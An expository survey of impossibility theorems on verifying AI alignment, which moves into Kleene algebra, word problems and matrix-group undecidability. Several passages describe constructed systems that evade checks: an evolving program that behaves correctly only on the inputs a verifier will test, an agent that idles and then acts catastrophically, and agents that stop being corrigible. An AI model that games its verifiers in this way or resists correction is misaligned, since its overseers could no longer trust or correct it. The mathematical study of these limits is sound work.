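The best-known impossibility theorems about AI systems start from the halting problem or from a generalisation of it that Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns the function that a program computes, which is undefined on any input where the program runs forever. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on this function, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program has at most 100 states, because that is a property of the program's description and can be checked by counting the states.

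Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. It first assumes that a program that never returns anything lacks the property, and takes a program q that has it. For any machine M and input w, one can write a program that runs M on w and, if M halts, does what q does. If M halts, this program computes the same function as q and so has the property. Otherwise it never returns anything and lacks the property. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore decide the halting problem. If programs that never return anything have the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it and the answers reversed.

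The proof requires the class of controllers to include the program "run M on w, then do what q does" for every machine M. It therefore does not apply to feed-forward networks, which cannot run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem to argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no algorithm can tell in general whether an AI system would harm humans. Melo, Máximo and colleagues made a similar argument about alignment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), revised as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume a computable judge that accepts or rejects each output of a model given its input, and they call a model aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. To show that no verifier can decide this for arbitrary models, they adapt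 the halting problem argument by constructing a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict wrong. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues use Gödel's theorems as well as the halting problem to argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) that any sufficiently expressive formal AI system will show undecidable behaviour.

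Melo and colleagues stress that their theorem is about *arbitrary* models, and they describe an infinite set of models whose alignment can still be proved. A designer starts with finitely many components that provably have the desired property and combines them by operations that provably preserve it. A program can list all the resulting models, and the construction of each one proves that it is aligned. The list necessarily leaves out many aligned models, but a designer can choose from those on it. One advocate of formal proof makes the same point in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, arguing that people cite the halting problem against verifying software in general, but designers need only verify systems they have built for the purpose.

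### Programs that always stop

Melo and colleagues also propose allowing only models that are certain to halt. A feed-forward network always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output, so alignment is decidable, though the computation is usually infeasible. Loops can remove the guarantee of halting. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker may never finish, and neither may an agent that keeps calling such a model. They suggest adding a counter that stops the whole system after a set number of steps, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces it into a final state.

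They conclude that alignment becomes decidable once halting is certain. This is false if inputs can have any length. For example, a program could read a number n and run some machine M for n steps, then return an unacceptable output if M has halted and an acceptable one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it is aligned exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide alignment for all programs of this form. Checking all 2ᴸ inputs works because the input length L is fixed. Setting one step limit for all inputs also works, since a program that stops after a thousand steps can read at most a thousand symbols.

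Gumbau Mezquita objects that even finite, halting machines do not allow a universal guarantee. The objection rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. One can translate a Turing machine into a logical sentence that describes a finite grid of tape cells and moments in time, and the sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. Therefore, no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search decides the question for one fixed configuration, which is the only case an engineer with one controller on one computer faces. However, that search can take too many steps to be practical. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for a bound of about 2⁸⁰ steps, whereas a one-megabit memory already has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

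In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses Rice's theorem to conclude that alignment is undecidable for systems that can simulate every Turing machine. For feed-forward ReLU networks, which are built from linear maps and the function max(0, x), Agarwal claims only that deciding alignment is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Some theoretical versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, can simulate every Turing machine. But Agarwal notes that the language models in use have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so the undecidability result doesn't cover them.

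One can filter a halting model's outputs instead of verifying the model. Melo and colleagues propose running the judge on each output and replacing a rejected one with a default that the judge accepts. The filtered system is then aligned whatever the network does. This works only if every input has an acceptable output, which may not be true in a closed loop. The braking car, for example, has no safe action once it is too close to the wall to stop. A filter would have to intervene earlier, so its judge must be able to identify the states from which the car can still stop.

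### Testing a system and reading its code

Agarwal adds a second theorem, that a sound and fast verifier must fail to certify some aligned systems. The main example is a system with one parameter θ that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the interval, so θ must be at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between these values. A verifier that tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from every system with θ between 0 and 0.1, so to be sound it must reject all of them, including the aligned ones. More tests make the gap smaller, but n tests always leave one at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

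Agarwal combines the two theorems into a trilemma in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. Exact solvers for networks are sound and complete but may take exponential time. Tools that compute bounds are sound and fast but incomplete. A program that calls every system aligned is fast and complete, since it never rejects an aligned system, but it is not sound.

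However, the proof of the second theorem assumes that the verifier gets information about the system only by running it. A verifier that can read the parameter only has to compare θ with 0.05. The theorem also doesn't apply to tools that compute bounds from a network's weights, since one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. It is correct only for testing. Agarwal also claims that the barrier would remain if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem in NP had a fast algorithm. This is wrong for a verifier that reads the weights, because checking a ReLU network against a linear specification on a bounded set of inputs would then have a fast algorithm that is both sound and complete.

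Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar theorem about systems that change over time. Suppose a verifier tests a system on a finite set of inputs at each stage and approves it if it behaves correctly on all of them. Then there is an evolving system that is faulty at every stage but that the verifier always approves. It behaves correctly on the inputs the verifier is about to inspect and wrongly on all the others, which anyone who read its code would discover.

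### Systems that rewrite themselves

The main new theorem in Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns self-modification. A computable operator Φ takes a program's code and returns the code of its successor. The successor's behavior may depend only on the present program's behavior, not on how its code is written. A program that never returns anything must count as unsafe. Φ must also be "disruptive", meaning that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and gives the program that never returns anything an unsafe successor. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having a successor with the same safety status.

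If Φ allows only a small, fixed set of changes, it might never turn a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita writes that the theorem doesn't apply in that case, although the system becomes less able to improve itself. Another option is to halt the system after every change and verify the new version before it runs.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. The theorem does not imply this, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it returns an answer on every input, and Φ produces the next version by deleting every answer except the one for input 0, so the next version is never safe. An algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is therefore correct for any program that we know to be safe. All the undecidability comes from programs whose present status we don't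 know.

The conclusion does hold for other operators. Suppose that a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and that Φ shifts the inputs by one, so that the successor does on input 0 what the present program does on input 1. We can know that the present program is safe without knowing what it does on input 1, where it may run an arbitrary machine and return 0 only if that machine halts. We therefore have to examine each operator separately to determine whether a safety guarantee can survive self-modification.

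### Proofs for single actions

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single interactions instead of whole systems. A string x encodes an input, the system's output and a policy that the output should satisfy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a long string of zeros has lower complexity than an equally long string of random digits. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal system and every sufficiently large n, the formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with its policy, and K(x) is greater than n".

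Suppose there were such proofs for arbitrarily large n. A program could then list all proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x in that proof. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n the program is therefore much shorter than n, yet it prints a string that no program of length n or less can print, which is a contradiction.

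Hasan infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity. But the theorem covers only the combined statement that an interaction is compliant and has high complexity. That statement has no proof because the claim about complexity has none, as Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974. Compliance may still be easy to check. Suppose the crude car, with T = 0.5 seconds, is between 10 and 11 metres from the wall, its distance p is written with a million random decimal digits, and the controller chooses a velocity v of −18 metres per second. This interaction has a complexity of around three million bits, but verifying that p + Tv > 0 only requires subtracting 9 from p.

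Hasan makes an exception for a system that attaches a proof of compliance to each output, which the verifier then checks. This design is reasonable because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. It also shows what is wrong with the inference, because if the verifier's formal system really could not prove that certain interactions comply, there would be no proof for the verifier to accept in those cases.

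### Programs that consult their own verifier

The theorems above do not apply to a verifier that may answer "don't know", but a result by Panigrahy and Sharan does. They published it in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which they revised with more modest terms as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026). They consider an AI system that receives a program and has to say whether it always halts, and they prove that no such system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. A system is accurate ("safe" in the 2025 version) if it is never wrong when it gives an answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning ("AGI" in 2025) if it can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

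In the simplest case, A always stops and makes no random choices. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G always halts, G goes into an endless loop, and otherwise G stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot output that G halts, because G would then loop. So A outputs something else, and G halts. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this that G halts, although A can never output that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and to other properties of the kind that Rice's theorem covers, assuming that A always stops and that running A doesn't itself produce the property in question.

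The argument also works with a time limit, where everything is decidable. For any number of steps T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and a short proof of this whose length doesn't grow with T. But A cannot give this answer unless it runs for almost T steps itself. The problem remains if A is allowed to state probabilities. If A always stops and its stated probabilities must be within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A has to abstain.

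How much this matters for a controller depends on whether it contains its own verifier, as G does. A brake controller normally does not. A second verifier that assumes A is accurate can certify G, but Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the second verifier has the same problem with its own version of G. They describe their result as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also speculate that programs that call the AI system judging them may not be far-fetched once such systems are general-purpose.

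### A limited horizon

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof uses an agent that idles while it simulates a program and takes a catastrophic action if the program halts. This agent works like the car that searches for a derivation of w. The question becomes decidable when it is limited to the first H steps, and Nayebi calls this restricted version a "decidable island".

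If the agent and its environment can make only finitely many different random choices in H steps, one can try them all, so the restricted question is decidable. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a fast randomised algorithm decides whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The algorithm in the proof simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and outputs "safe" if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass.

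A fast and reliable test for zero probability probably doesn't exist. An agent could assign random truth values to the variables of a logical formula and misbehave if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, and a fast way to decide this would solve every problem in NP quickly. If the formula has 20 variables and only one assignment makes it true, the agent misbehaves about once in a million runs, and a few thousand simulations will most likely miss it. The limited horizon makes the question decidable, but simulation is fast only because it gives a statistical answer.

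Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to a class of agents for which verification is decidable, and therefore prefers limited horizons, statistical guarantees and several layers of protection. Melo and colleagues recommend that restriction. The theorems are compatible with both views, which differ about what developers can be persuaded to build.

### Halting problem or word problem

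These impossibility proofs all start from the halting problem, Rice's theorem, Gödel's theorems or Kolmogorov complexity rather than the word problem for groups. If a system can run any program, the halting problem translates directly into a question about that system, as with Nayebi's agent. Using the word problem would add an unnecessary step, since the proof of the Novikov-Boone theorem itself starts from the halting problem.

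The word problem is a more natural starting point for systems that combine simple steps by an associative product and have no obvious way to run a program. A sequence of actions is such a product, and so is a sequence of matrices applied to a state one after another. When different sequences of actions have the same effect, these equalities are relations between words. One can take these relations from a monoid with an undecidable word problem, without first building a computer out of the actions.

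## Program equivalence when some actions are assumed equal

Suppose a car's computer has an action p that writes the position to one file and an action v that writes the velocity to another. One program repeats "p, then v" and a second repeats "v, then p". After the same number of rounds, both leave the same two files, although they performed different sequences of actions. To prove this, a verifier needs the assumption pv = vp, which is a relation between words, like those used to present a monoid. Whether two programs are equivalent can therefore depend on which words are equal in some monoid.

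### An algebra of programs

Kleene algebra builds programs from single actions with three operations. The product ef runs e and then f, the sum e + f runs either e or f, without specifying which, and e* runs e zero or more times. The constant 1 does nothing, and 0 has no runs. The inequality e ≤ f is short for e + f = f and means that every run of e is also a run of f.

Ordinary branches and loops also need tests. A test is an action that does nothing if a condition holds and aborts the run if it doesn't. Let t test whether the nearest obstacle is more than ten metres away, and let t̄ be the opposite test. If d drives and b brakes, then "if t, drive, otherwise brake" becomes td + t̄b, and "while t, drive" becomes (td)*t̄. The sum allows either branch, but a run aborts if it takes the branch whose test fails.

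Each expression denotes a set of words, which are the action sequences that the program could perform. If two expressions denote the same set, the programs are equivalent whatever their actions do. Kappé (2025), in *On Propositional Program Equivalence*, illustrates this with two programs that visit the nodes of a tree, one with three loops and one with a single loop. The same equivalence holds if the actions control a car instead. The first program brakes while an obstacle is near. Then, as long as the car has not arrived, it drives a little and brakes while an obstacle is near. The second program has one loop, which runs while an obstacle is near or the car has not arrived. On each pass, it brakes if an obstacle is near and otherwise drives a little. Both programs always take the same actions in the same order.

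An algorithm can decide this kind of equivalence. It turns each expression into a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it at the end. The algorithm can always build the automaton so that, from each state, each letter leads to exactly one next state. If two such automata have m and n states and accept different sets of words, they disagree on some word with fewer than mn letters, because any longer word on which they disagree would take them through the same pair of states twice, and the part between could be cut out. The algorithm therefore only needs to test the finitely many words with fewer than mn letters.

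The number of states in the automata may be exponential in the length of the expressions. In general the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For programs whose only choices are "if" and "while", Kappé describes an algorithm that runs in nearly linear time.

The computer scientist Dexter Kozen proved in 1994 that a short list of axioms is enough to derive all these equations. The most important axioms concern repetition. One is the induction rule that if ef ≤ f, then e*f ≤ f. If running e once before f achieves nothing that f couldn't do alone, the same is true of running e any number of times before f.

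### Adding equations between words

The expression (pv)* denotes the set containing the empty word, pv, pvpv and so on, while (vp)* denotes the set containing the empty word, vp, vpvp and so on. The two sets share only the empty word, so we cannot prove the programs equivalent from the axioms alone. If we assume pv = vp, we can prove it in one step by replacing pv with vp inside the star. The same assumption implies (p + v)* = p*v*, since we can sort any sequence of the two actions so that every p comes first.

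*Partial Reductions for Kleene Algebra with Linear Hypotheses* (Chung and Kappé, 2026) gives an example of two programs. One performs an action B and then repeats an action A while a test succeeds. The other runs the loop first and then performs B. The programs are equivalent if B commutes with A and does not affect the test. In a car, B might switch on the headlamps and A might apply the brakes for a moment.

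Let E be the set of assumptions, a finite set of equations between words, and let M be the monoid that E presents. A rational subset of M is a set built from single elements of M by union, product and repetition. Every expression denotes a rational subset, the set of elements that its words stand for. Kozen proved that an equation between expressions follows from E in all star-continuous Kleene algebras exactly when both sides denote the same rational subset of M, as Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recall in *Kleene Algebra with Transitive Commutativity Conditions*.

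A Kleene algebra is star-continuous if ef*g is always the least upper bound of eg, efg, effg and so on. This means that anything a loop can do, it does in some finite number of rounds. *On the Complexity of the Horn Theory of REL* (Hardin and Kozen, 2003) remarks that all naturally occurring Kleene algebras have this property.

The proof starts from the fact that the rational subsets of M form a star-continuous Kleene algebra in which E holds, so any equation that follows from E is true of them. For the converse, star-continuity makes every expression the least upper bound of its words. If two expressions denote the same subset of M, then E makes each word of either expression equal to some word of the other, so the two least upper bounds are equal. In the example, an element of M is a pair of numbers that counts the p's and the v's. Both (pv)* and (vp)* denote the set of pairs (0, 0), (1,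 1), (2, 2) and so on.

### Straight-line programs

A straight-line program has no choices or loops, so it is a single word and denotes a single element of M. By Kozen's theorem, two straight-line programs are equivalent under E exactly when their words are equal in M, so comparing them is the word problem of M. Doumane, Kuperberg and colleagues point out in *Kleene Algebra with Hypotheses* that star-continuity doesn't matter here because neither expression contains a star.

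If E presents a monoid with an undecidable word problem, no algorithm can decide which straight-line programs are equivalent under E. Five letters and seven relations are enough, as Ceitin's monoid shows. The theorem of Novikov and Boone applies directly if every action can be undone. Adding an action A with aA = 1 and Aa = 1 for each action a makes M a group. If E also includes the equation r = 1 for each relator r of a group with an undecidable word problem, no algorithm can decide which sequences of actions must cancel out under these assumptions.

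Equivalence can be undecidable even for trivial controllers. If a learned controller always issues the action sequence u, whatever it observes, and a trusted reference always issues w, then for some fixed E no algorithm can decide for all u and w whether the two controllers are equivalent under E. This undecidability comes from the assumptions in E, not from the controller's training or the size of its network.

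However, this result concerns only what follows from E, meaning what is true of *all* actions that satisfy E. The actions of a particular machine usually satisfy further equations. If the machine has a thousand possible states, one can run both sequences from every state and compare the results. Even with infinitely many states, one can run both sequences from any given state, provided that a computer can simulate the actions and compare states. The theorem therefore limits a verifier whose only information about the actions is E.

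### How undecidable the problem is

When programs contain loops, the equivalence problem can be harder than the word problem. Kozen (1997), in *On the Complexity of Reasoning in Kleene Algebra*, determined its exact complexity in star-continuous Kleene algebra for three kinds of assumption.

If all assumptions have the form pq = qp, the problem is Π⁰₁-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a machine runs forever. To confirm that two programs differ, a search can go through the words of each and look for one that cannot be rearranged, using these equations, into a word of the other. A word has only finitely many rearrangements, so each check ends. The search eventually finds a counterexample if one exists, but never stops if the programs are equivalent.

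If the assumptions are arbitrary equations between words, the problem is Π⁰₂-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a program halts on *every* input. Two programs are now equivalent if every word of either can be derived from some word of the other using the equations in E. We can no longer always confirm a counterexample, even when we are given one, because the search for a matching word and a derivation may go on forever. A hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could recognise counterexamples, but even with its help no algorithm could decide equivalence.

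The hardest case allows equations between any expressions, including those with loops. The problem is then Π¹₁-complete. Hardin and Kozen proved the same for programs interpreted as relations between states. To explain the difficulty, they take a graph whose vertices are the natural numbers and a machine that decides which vertices have an arrow between them, and ask whether every path from a given vertex eventually ends. Equations between words describe the machine, and one further assumption, t ≤ sa*, represents the choice of the next vertex as a choice of any number of a's. Two expressions then satisfy a certain inequality exactly when no path from the given vertex goes on forever. Deciding this means considering all infinite sequences of numbers. It would be impossible even with a device for the halting problem, a second device for the halting problem of machines that use the first, and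 so on for any finite number of stages.

Without star-continuity, all three problems are semi-decidable, because the axioms and rules of Kleene algebra form a finite list and a computer can enumerate the proofs. Every equation that follows from them therefore has a proof that serves as its certificate. With star-continuity and commuting actions, certificates exist for inequivalent programs instead. In *Kleene algebra with commutativity conditions is undecidable*, Azevedo de Amorim, Zhang and Gaboardi (2024) conclude that the two theories cannot coincide, since otherwise both answers would have certificates and the problem would be decidable. So some programs are equivalent, in the sense that their action sequences match up to the permitted swaps, but cannot be proved equivalent from the axioms of Kleene algebra.

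### The boundary for commuting actions

Equivalence of straight-line programs remains decidable when certain pairs of actions are assumed to commute, because a word has finitely many rearrangements and one can list them all. Any undecidability must therefore come from loops. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that equivalence in Kleene algebra under such assumptions is decidable if and only if commuting is transitive, which means that whenever a commutes with b and b commutes with c, a also commutes with c. Oscar Ibarra in 1978 and Alberto Bertoni and colleagues in 1982 had established the same condition for sets of words, and hence for star-continuous algebras.

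When commuting is transitive, the letters divide into classes, and two letters commute exactly when they are in the same class. Suppose that a and b form one class and c and d another. The word abacdc then consists of the block aba, with two a's and one b, followed by the block cdc, with two c's and one d. Another word is equal to it exactly when its blocks have the same letter counts in the same order, as in baaccd.

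For programs with loops, the algorithm has to compare sets of possible counts. By a theorem of Rohit Parikh, each of these sets can be built by starting from one of finitely many combinations of counts and adding any multiples of finitely many others. An algorithm can compute intersections and complements of such sets, so it can divide the sets that occur in the two programs into disjoint pieces. It then treats each piece as a single letter and compares finite automata, as in the case without assumptions.

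Few realistic sets of actions are transitive in this sense. Let a set the car's velocity to −5 metres per second, let c set it to −10, and let b switch on the headlamps. Then b commutes with both a and c, but a and c don't commute with each other, because the car keeps the last velocity it received. Xu and colleagues prove that three letters with this pattern are enough for undecidability. No smaller example exists, because commuting is always transitive with two letters.

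The proof uses b as a counter. Since b commutes with everything, only the number of b's in a word matters. The other letters record the configurations of a Turing machine in sequence. The proof begins with a separate letter for each symbol and later replaces these letters with code words in a and c. Xu and colleagues construct an expression for every word except those that correctly record a halting run and contain exactly one b for each symbol. If the machine never halts, no such record exists, and the expression denotes every possible word. The machine therefore runs forever exactly when the expression is equivalent to (a + b + c)*, the program that can perform any sequence of actions.

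The difficult part is describing the records that contain a false step. A step of the machine changes at most three neighbouring symbols, so one can detect an error by comparing three symbols of one configuration with the three at the same place in the next. But configurations can have any length, and a finite automaton cannot store how far along it found the first three. The expression therefore uses the counter to check that the two places match. In the first configuration, it uses two b's per symbol before the suspected place and one per symbol from there on. In the next, it uses none before the suspected place and one per symbol from there on. Each symbol before the place thus contributes one b too many in the first configuration and one too few in the second, so the total is right exactly when both places are equally far along. If there are seven symbols before the place in the first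 configuration and eight before the place in the second, the total is one b short.

This settles the star-continuous case. In ordinary Kleene algebra, which has only induction rules for reasoning about loops, Xu and colleagues could not show that the equation is provable for every machine that runs forever. They show it for machines that enter a trap, a state that the machine never leaves. If a machine enters its trap after n steps, every supposed record of a halting run contains either the trap or an error within the first n steps, so the proof has to deal with only a limited part of the run. If the machine halts, the equation is false.

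This is enough to prove undecidability, by an argument like the one for the halting problem. If an algorithm could decide which of the equations are provable, we could build a machine that runs the algorithm on the machine's own equation, halts if the answer is "provable" and enters its trap otherwise. The algorithm's answer would be wrong in either case, so no such algorithm exists.

In 1996 Kozen asked whether commuting actions can make equivalence in ordinary Kleene algebra undecidable, and the question remained open for almost thirty years. Kuznetsov (2023) and Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues independently found the first proofs that they can. Kuznetsov's proof uses four letters, where a and b each commute with c and d. These are also the first four relations of Ceitin's monoid. Adding three more relations makes equivalence undecidable even for straight-line programs, but for programs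 with loops the four are enough. The proof by Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues needs more letters but also works without the induction rules. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of letters to three and show that the problem is undecidable even when one of the two programs is fixed as the program that may do anything.

### Assumptions that keep equivalence decidable

Several other kinds of assumption do no harm. Doumane and colleagues list the following:

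- e = 0, which means that the program e can never run to completion. One adds to both programs all action sequences that contain a run of e, and compares the results as if there were no assumption.
- a ≤ 1, which means that the single action a either does nothing or aborts, like a test. To check whether e ≤ f, one takes the automaton for f and lets it ignore the letter a in every state.
- 1 = a + b + c, or any other sum of single actions, which typically means that a list of cases covers every situation. Cohen had left this case open in 1994, and Doumane and colleagues proved it decidable.
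- a = aa, which means that doing a twice is the same as doing it once, and 1 = aa, which means that doing a twice undoes it. Switching on the headlamps satisfies a = aa, and pressing a button that toggles them satisfies 1 = aa.

Small changes to the assumptions can destroy decidability. Equivalence remains decidable under the assumption 1 = b + c, but Doumane and colleagues prove that assumptions of the form a ≤ b + c make it undecidable. In *Continuous Algebras with Hypotheses*, Mulder and Wagemaker (2026) collect the known cases in which a set of axioms proves everything that follows from the assumptions. They consider it illusory to hope for one system of axioms that does so in all cases.

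Some other assumptions can be rewritten in the form e = 0. Hardin and Kozen mention the assumption p = pb, where b is a test, which means that b always holds after p. This is equivalent to pb̄ = 0, which means that b never fails after p. Safety properties can also be written this way. Let s test whether the car is in a certain set of states that includes no crash. The assumption sps̄ = 0 means that the action p never takes the car out of this set. If svs̄ = 0 also holds, then s(p + v)*s̄ = 0 follows, so no sequence of the two actions takes the car out of the set. An algorithm can check any conclusion of this kind, because all the assumptions have the form e = 0. The assumptions have to come from an analysis of how the car moves.

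### What a learned controller would need

None of this applies directly to a neural network that turns a measured distance into a brake pressure. Kleene algebra requires finitely many actions and tests, while the network works with numbers. One first has to divide the distances into ranges and the brake pressures into levels, then extract a program from the network and show that the two behave the same. Equivalence between this program and a reference program is then decidable if one adds no assumptions, and the check is fast if both programs contain only "if" and "while".

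Engineers can choose which assumptions to use, and they need them only if the two programs may reach the same result by different sequences of actions. An equivalence that follows from some of the assumptions also follows from all of them, so leaving some out never produces a false proof. In the headlamp example, engineers could keep the assumption that b commutes with a and drop the one that b commutes with c. Commuting is then transitive and the verifier always stops, but it may fail to prove the equivalence of some programs that differ only in the order of b and c.

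Chung and Kappé instead keep all the assumptions and accept that their method doesn't work for every program. For each program, they try to build a finite automaton that accepts all the words the assumptions allow in place of the program's own. If they succeed for both programs, comparing the two automata decides whether the programs are equivalent. This can work for particular programs even where the general problem is undecidable. But it fails for (pv)* with pv = vp, although that case is decidable. The automaton would have to accept exactly the words with as many p's as v's, and no finite automaton can keep track of an unlimited surplus of one letter. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues handles this example by comparing counts.

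## Switched linear systems and products of matrices

A switched linear system has a state x, which is a list of numbers, and finitely many matrices. At each step t a controller chooses one of the matrices, Aₜ, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ.

Take the car that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and let its controller choose once a second between coasting and braking. The state consists of the distance p to the wall, the velocity v (negative when the car approaches the wall) and the constant 1. Coasting adds v to p. Braking does the same and also adds 5 to v.

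```
         1 1 0             1 1 0
coast =  0 1 0    brake =  0 1 5
         0 0 1             0 0 1
```

A switching sequence is a product of these matrices, with the matrix for the first step on the right. Braking and then coasting adds 2v + 5 to p, while coasting and then braking adds 2v, so the two matrices do not commute.

We can check whether two switching sequences have the same effect on every state by multiplying the matrices in each sequence and comparing the products. The word problem is therefore decidable for groups of matrices with rational entries. Dong and Rauzy (2026), in *Torsion-freeness problem for matrix groups*, credit Malcev with the general result, which covers finitely generated groups of matrices over any field. The groups of Novikov and Boone have undecidable word problems, so none of them is a group of matrices. Novikov and Boone's theorem has consequences for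 matrices through a different question, the membership problem, which is whether any switching sequence produces a given matrix.

### Mikhailova's subgroup

The link is a construction by K. A. Mikhailova. Let G be a group with generators x₁, …, xₖ and relators r₁, …, rₘ. Consider pairs (u, v) of words in the generators and their inverses, where two words count as the same only if cancellation makes them so. Pairs multiply component by component, so (u, v)(u′, v′) = (uu′, vv′). The pairs whose two words are equal *in G* form a subgroup, and finitely many pairs generate it:

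- (xᵢ, xᵢ) for each generator xᵢ
- (1, rⱼ) for each relator rⱼ

Each of these pairs belongs to the subgroup, because rⱼ = 1 in G. For the converse, suppose that u = v in G. Then u⁻¹v is the identity in G, so it is a product of conjugates trt⁻¹ of relators and their inverses. We can produce each conjugate in the second component, since

(1, trt⁻¹) = (t, t)(1, r)(t, t)⁻¹,

and (t, t) is a product of pairs (xᵢ, xᵢ) and their inverses. Multiplying these gives (1, u⁻¹v), and (u, u)(1, u⁻¹v) = (u, v).

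The pair (w, 1) lies in the subgroup exactly when w = 1 in G. For the group ⟨a | aaa⟩, the generating pairs are (a, a) and (1, aaa). The subgroup contains (aaa, 1), which equals (a, a)³(1, aaa)⁻¹, but it does not contain (aa, 1).

Bogopolski and Ventura (2008) state in *A recursive presentation for Mihailova's subgroup* that membership in the subgroup is decidable if and only if the word problem of G is. Equality inside the subgroup is easy to check by cancelling in both components, and all the difficulty of G's word problem lies in deciding which pairs belong to the subgroup.

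### Pairs of words as 4 × 4 matrices

It remains to turn pairs of words into matrices. Ko, Niskanen and Potapov (2017), in *On the Identity Problem for the Special Linear Group*, give the standard code for two letters:

```
a =  1 2    a⁻¹ =  1 -2    b =  1 0    b⁻¹ =   1 0
     0 1           0  1         2 1           -2 1
```

A word's matrix is the identity only if the word cancels completely. Multiplying a vector by aⁿ adds 2n times its second coordinate to its first. If n is not zero and the second coordinate is larger in absolute value, this makes the first larger. Powers of b do the reverse. A word that begins and ends with a power of a therefore takes the vector (0, 1) to one whose first coordinate is larger, so its matrix is not the identity. Every other word that does not cancel completely has a conjugate of this form. If G has more than two generators, one can write the i-th as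 aⁱba⁻ⁱ, which creates no new equalities.

The code for a pair (u, v) is a 4 × 4 matrix with the matrix of u in the upper left block, the matrix of v in the lower right block and zeros elsewhere. For example:

```
          1 2 0 0             1 0 0 0               1 0 0 0
(a, a) =  0 1 0 0   (b, b) =  2 1 0 0   (1, aaa) =  0 1 0 0
          0 0 1 2             0 0 1 0               0 0 1 6
          0 0 0 1             0 0 2 1               0 0 0 1
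```

All these matrices have integer entries and determinant 1. Let G have an undecidable word problem, and let the switched system consist of the matrices for Mikhailova's generating pairs and their inverses. Some switching sequence produces the matrix of (w, 1) exactly when w = 1 in G. No algorithm can decide this for every w, so no algorithm can decide for every target matrix whether some switching sequence produces it, even when the list of matrices in the system is fixed. *Unsolvability of the isomorphism problem for [free abelian]-by-free groups* (2008) notes that there is a suitable G with two generators and 12 relators, which gives 14 pairs and, with the inverses, 28 matrices.

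A switching sequence that produces (w, 1) encodes a derivation of w = 1 from the relators, so no computable function of the target bounds the length of the shortest such sequence.

### An unsafe state instead of a target matrix

Engineers are usually less interested in a particular matrix than in whether the state can reach an unsafe set, such as p ≤ 0. Breuillard and Kocharyan (2024) reduce the word problem to a question of this kind in *Undecidability of the stabilizer and zero-in-the-corner problems for matrix groups*.

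Left-multiplying a 2 × 2 matrix with first column (y, z) by another matrix changes y and z linearly, and it also changes y², yz and z² linearly. For instance, if the new column is (3y + 2z, y + z), the new value of z² is y² + 2yz + z². A switched linear system with 3 × 3 matrices can therefore keep track of these three numbers.

Breuillard and Kocharyan now use different matrices for the letters a and b:

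```
a =  3 2    b =  1 1
     1 1         2 3
```

These also create no equalities beyond cancellation, and every product other than the identity has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) above 2 or below −2. If a product has z = 0, its diagonal entries are both 1 or both −1, because its entries are integers and its determinant is 1. Its trace is then 2 or −2, so the product must be the identity. Therefore z² is zero for the identity and positive for every other product.

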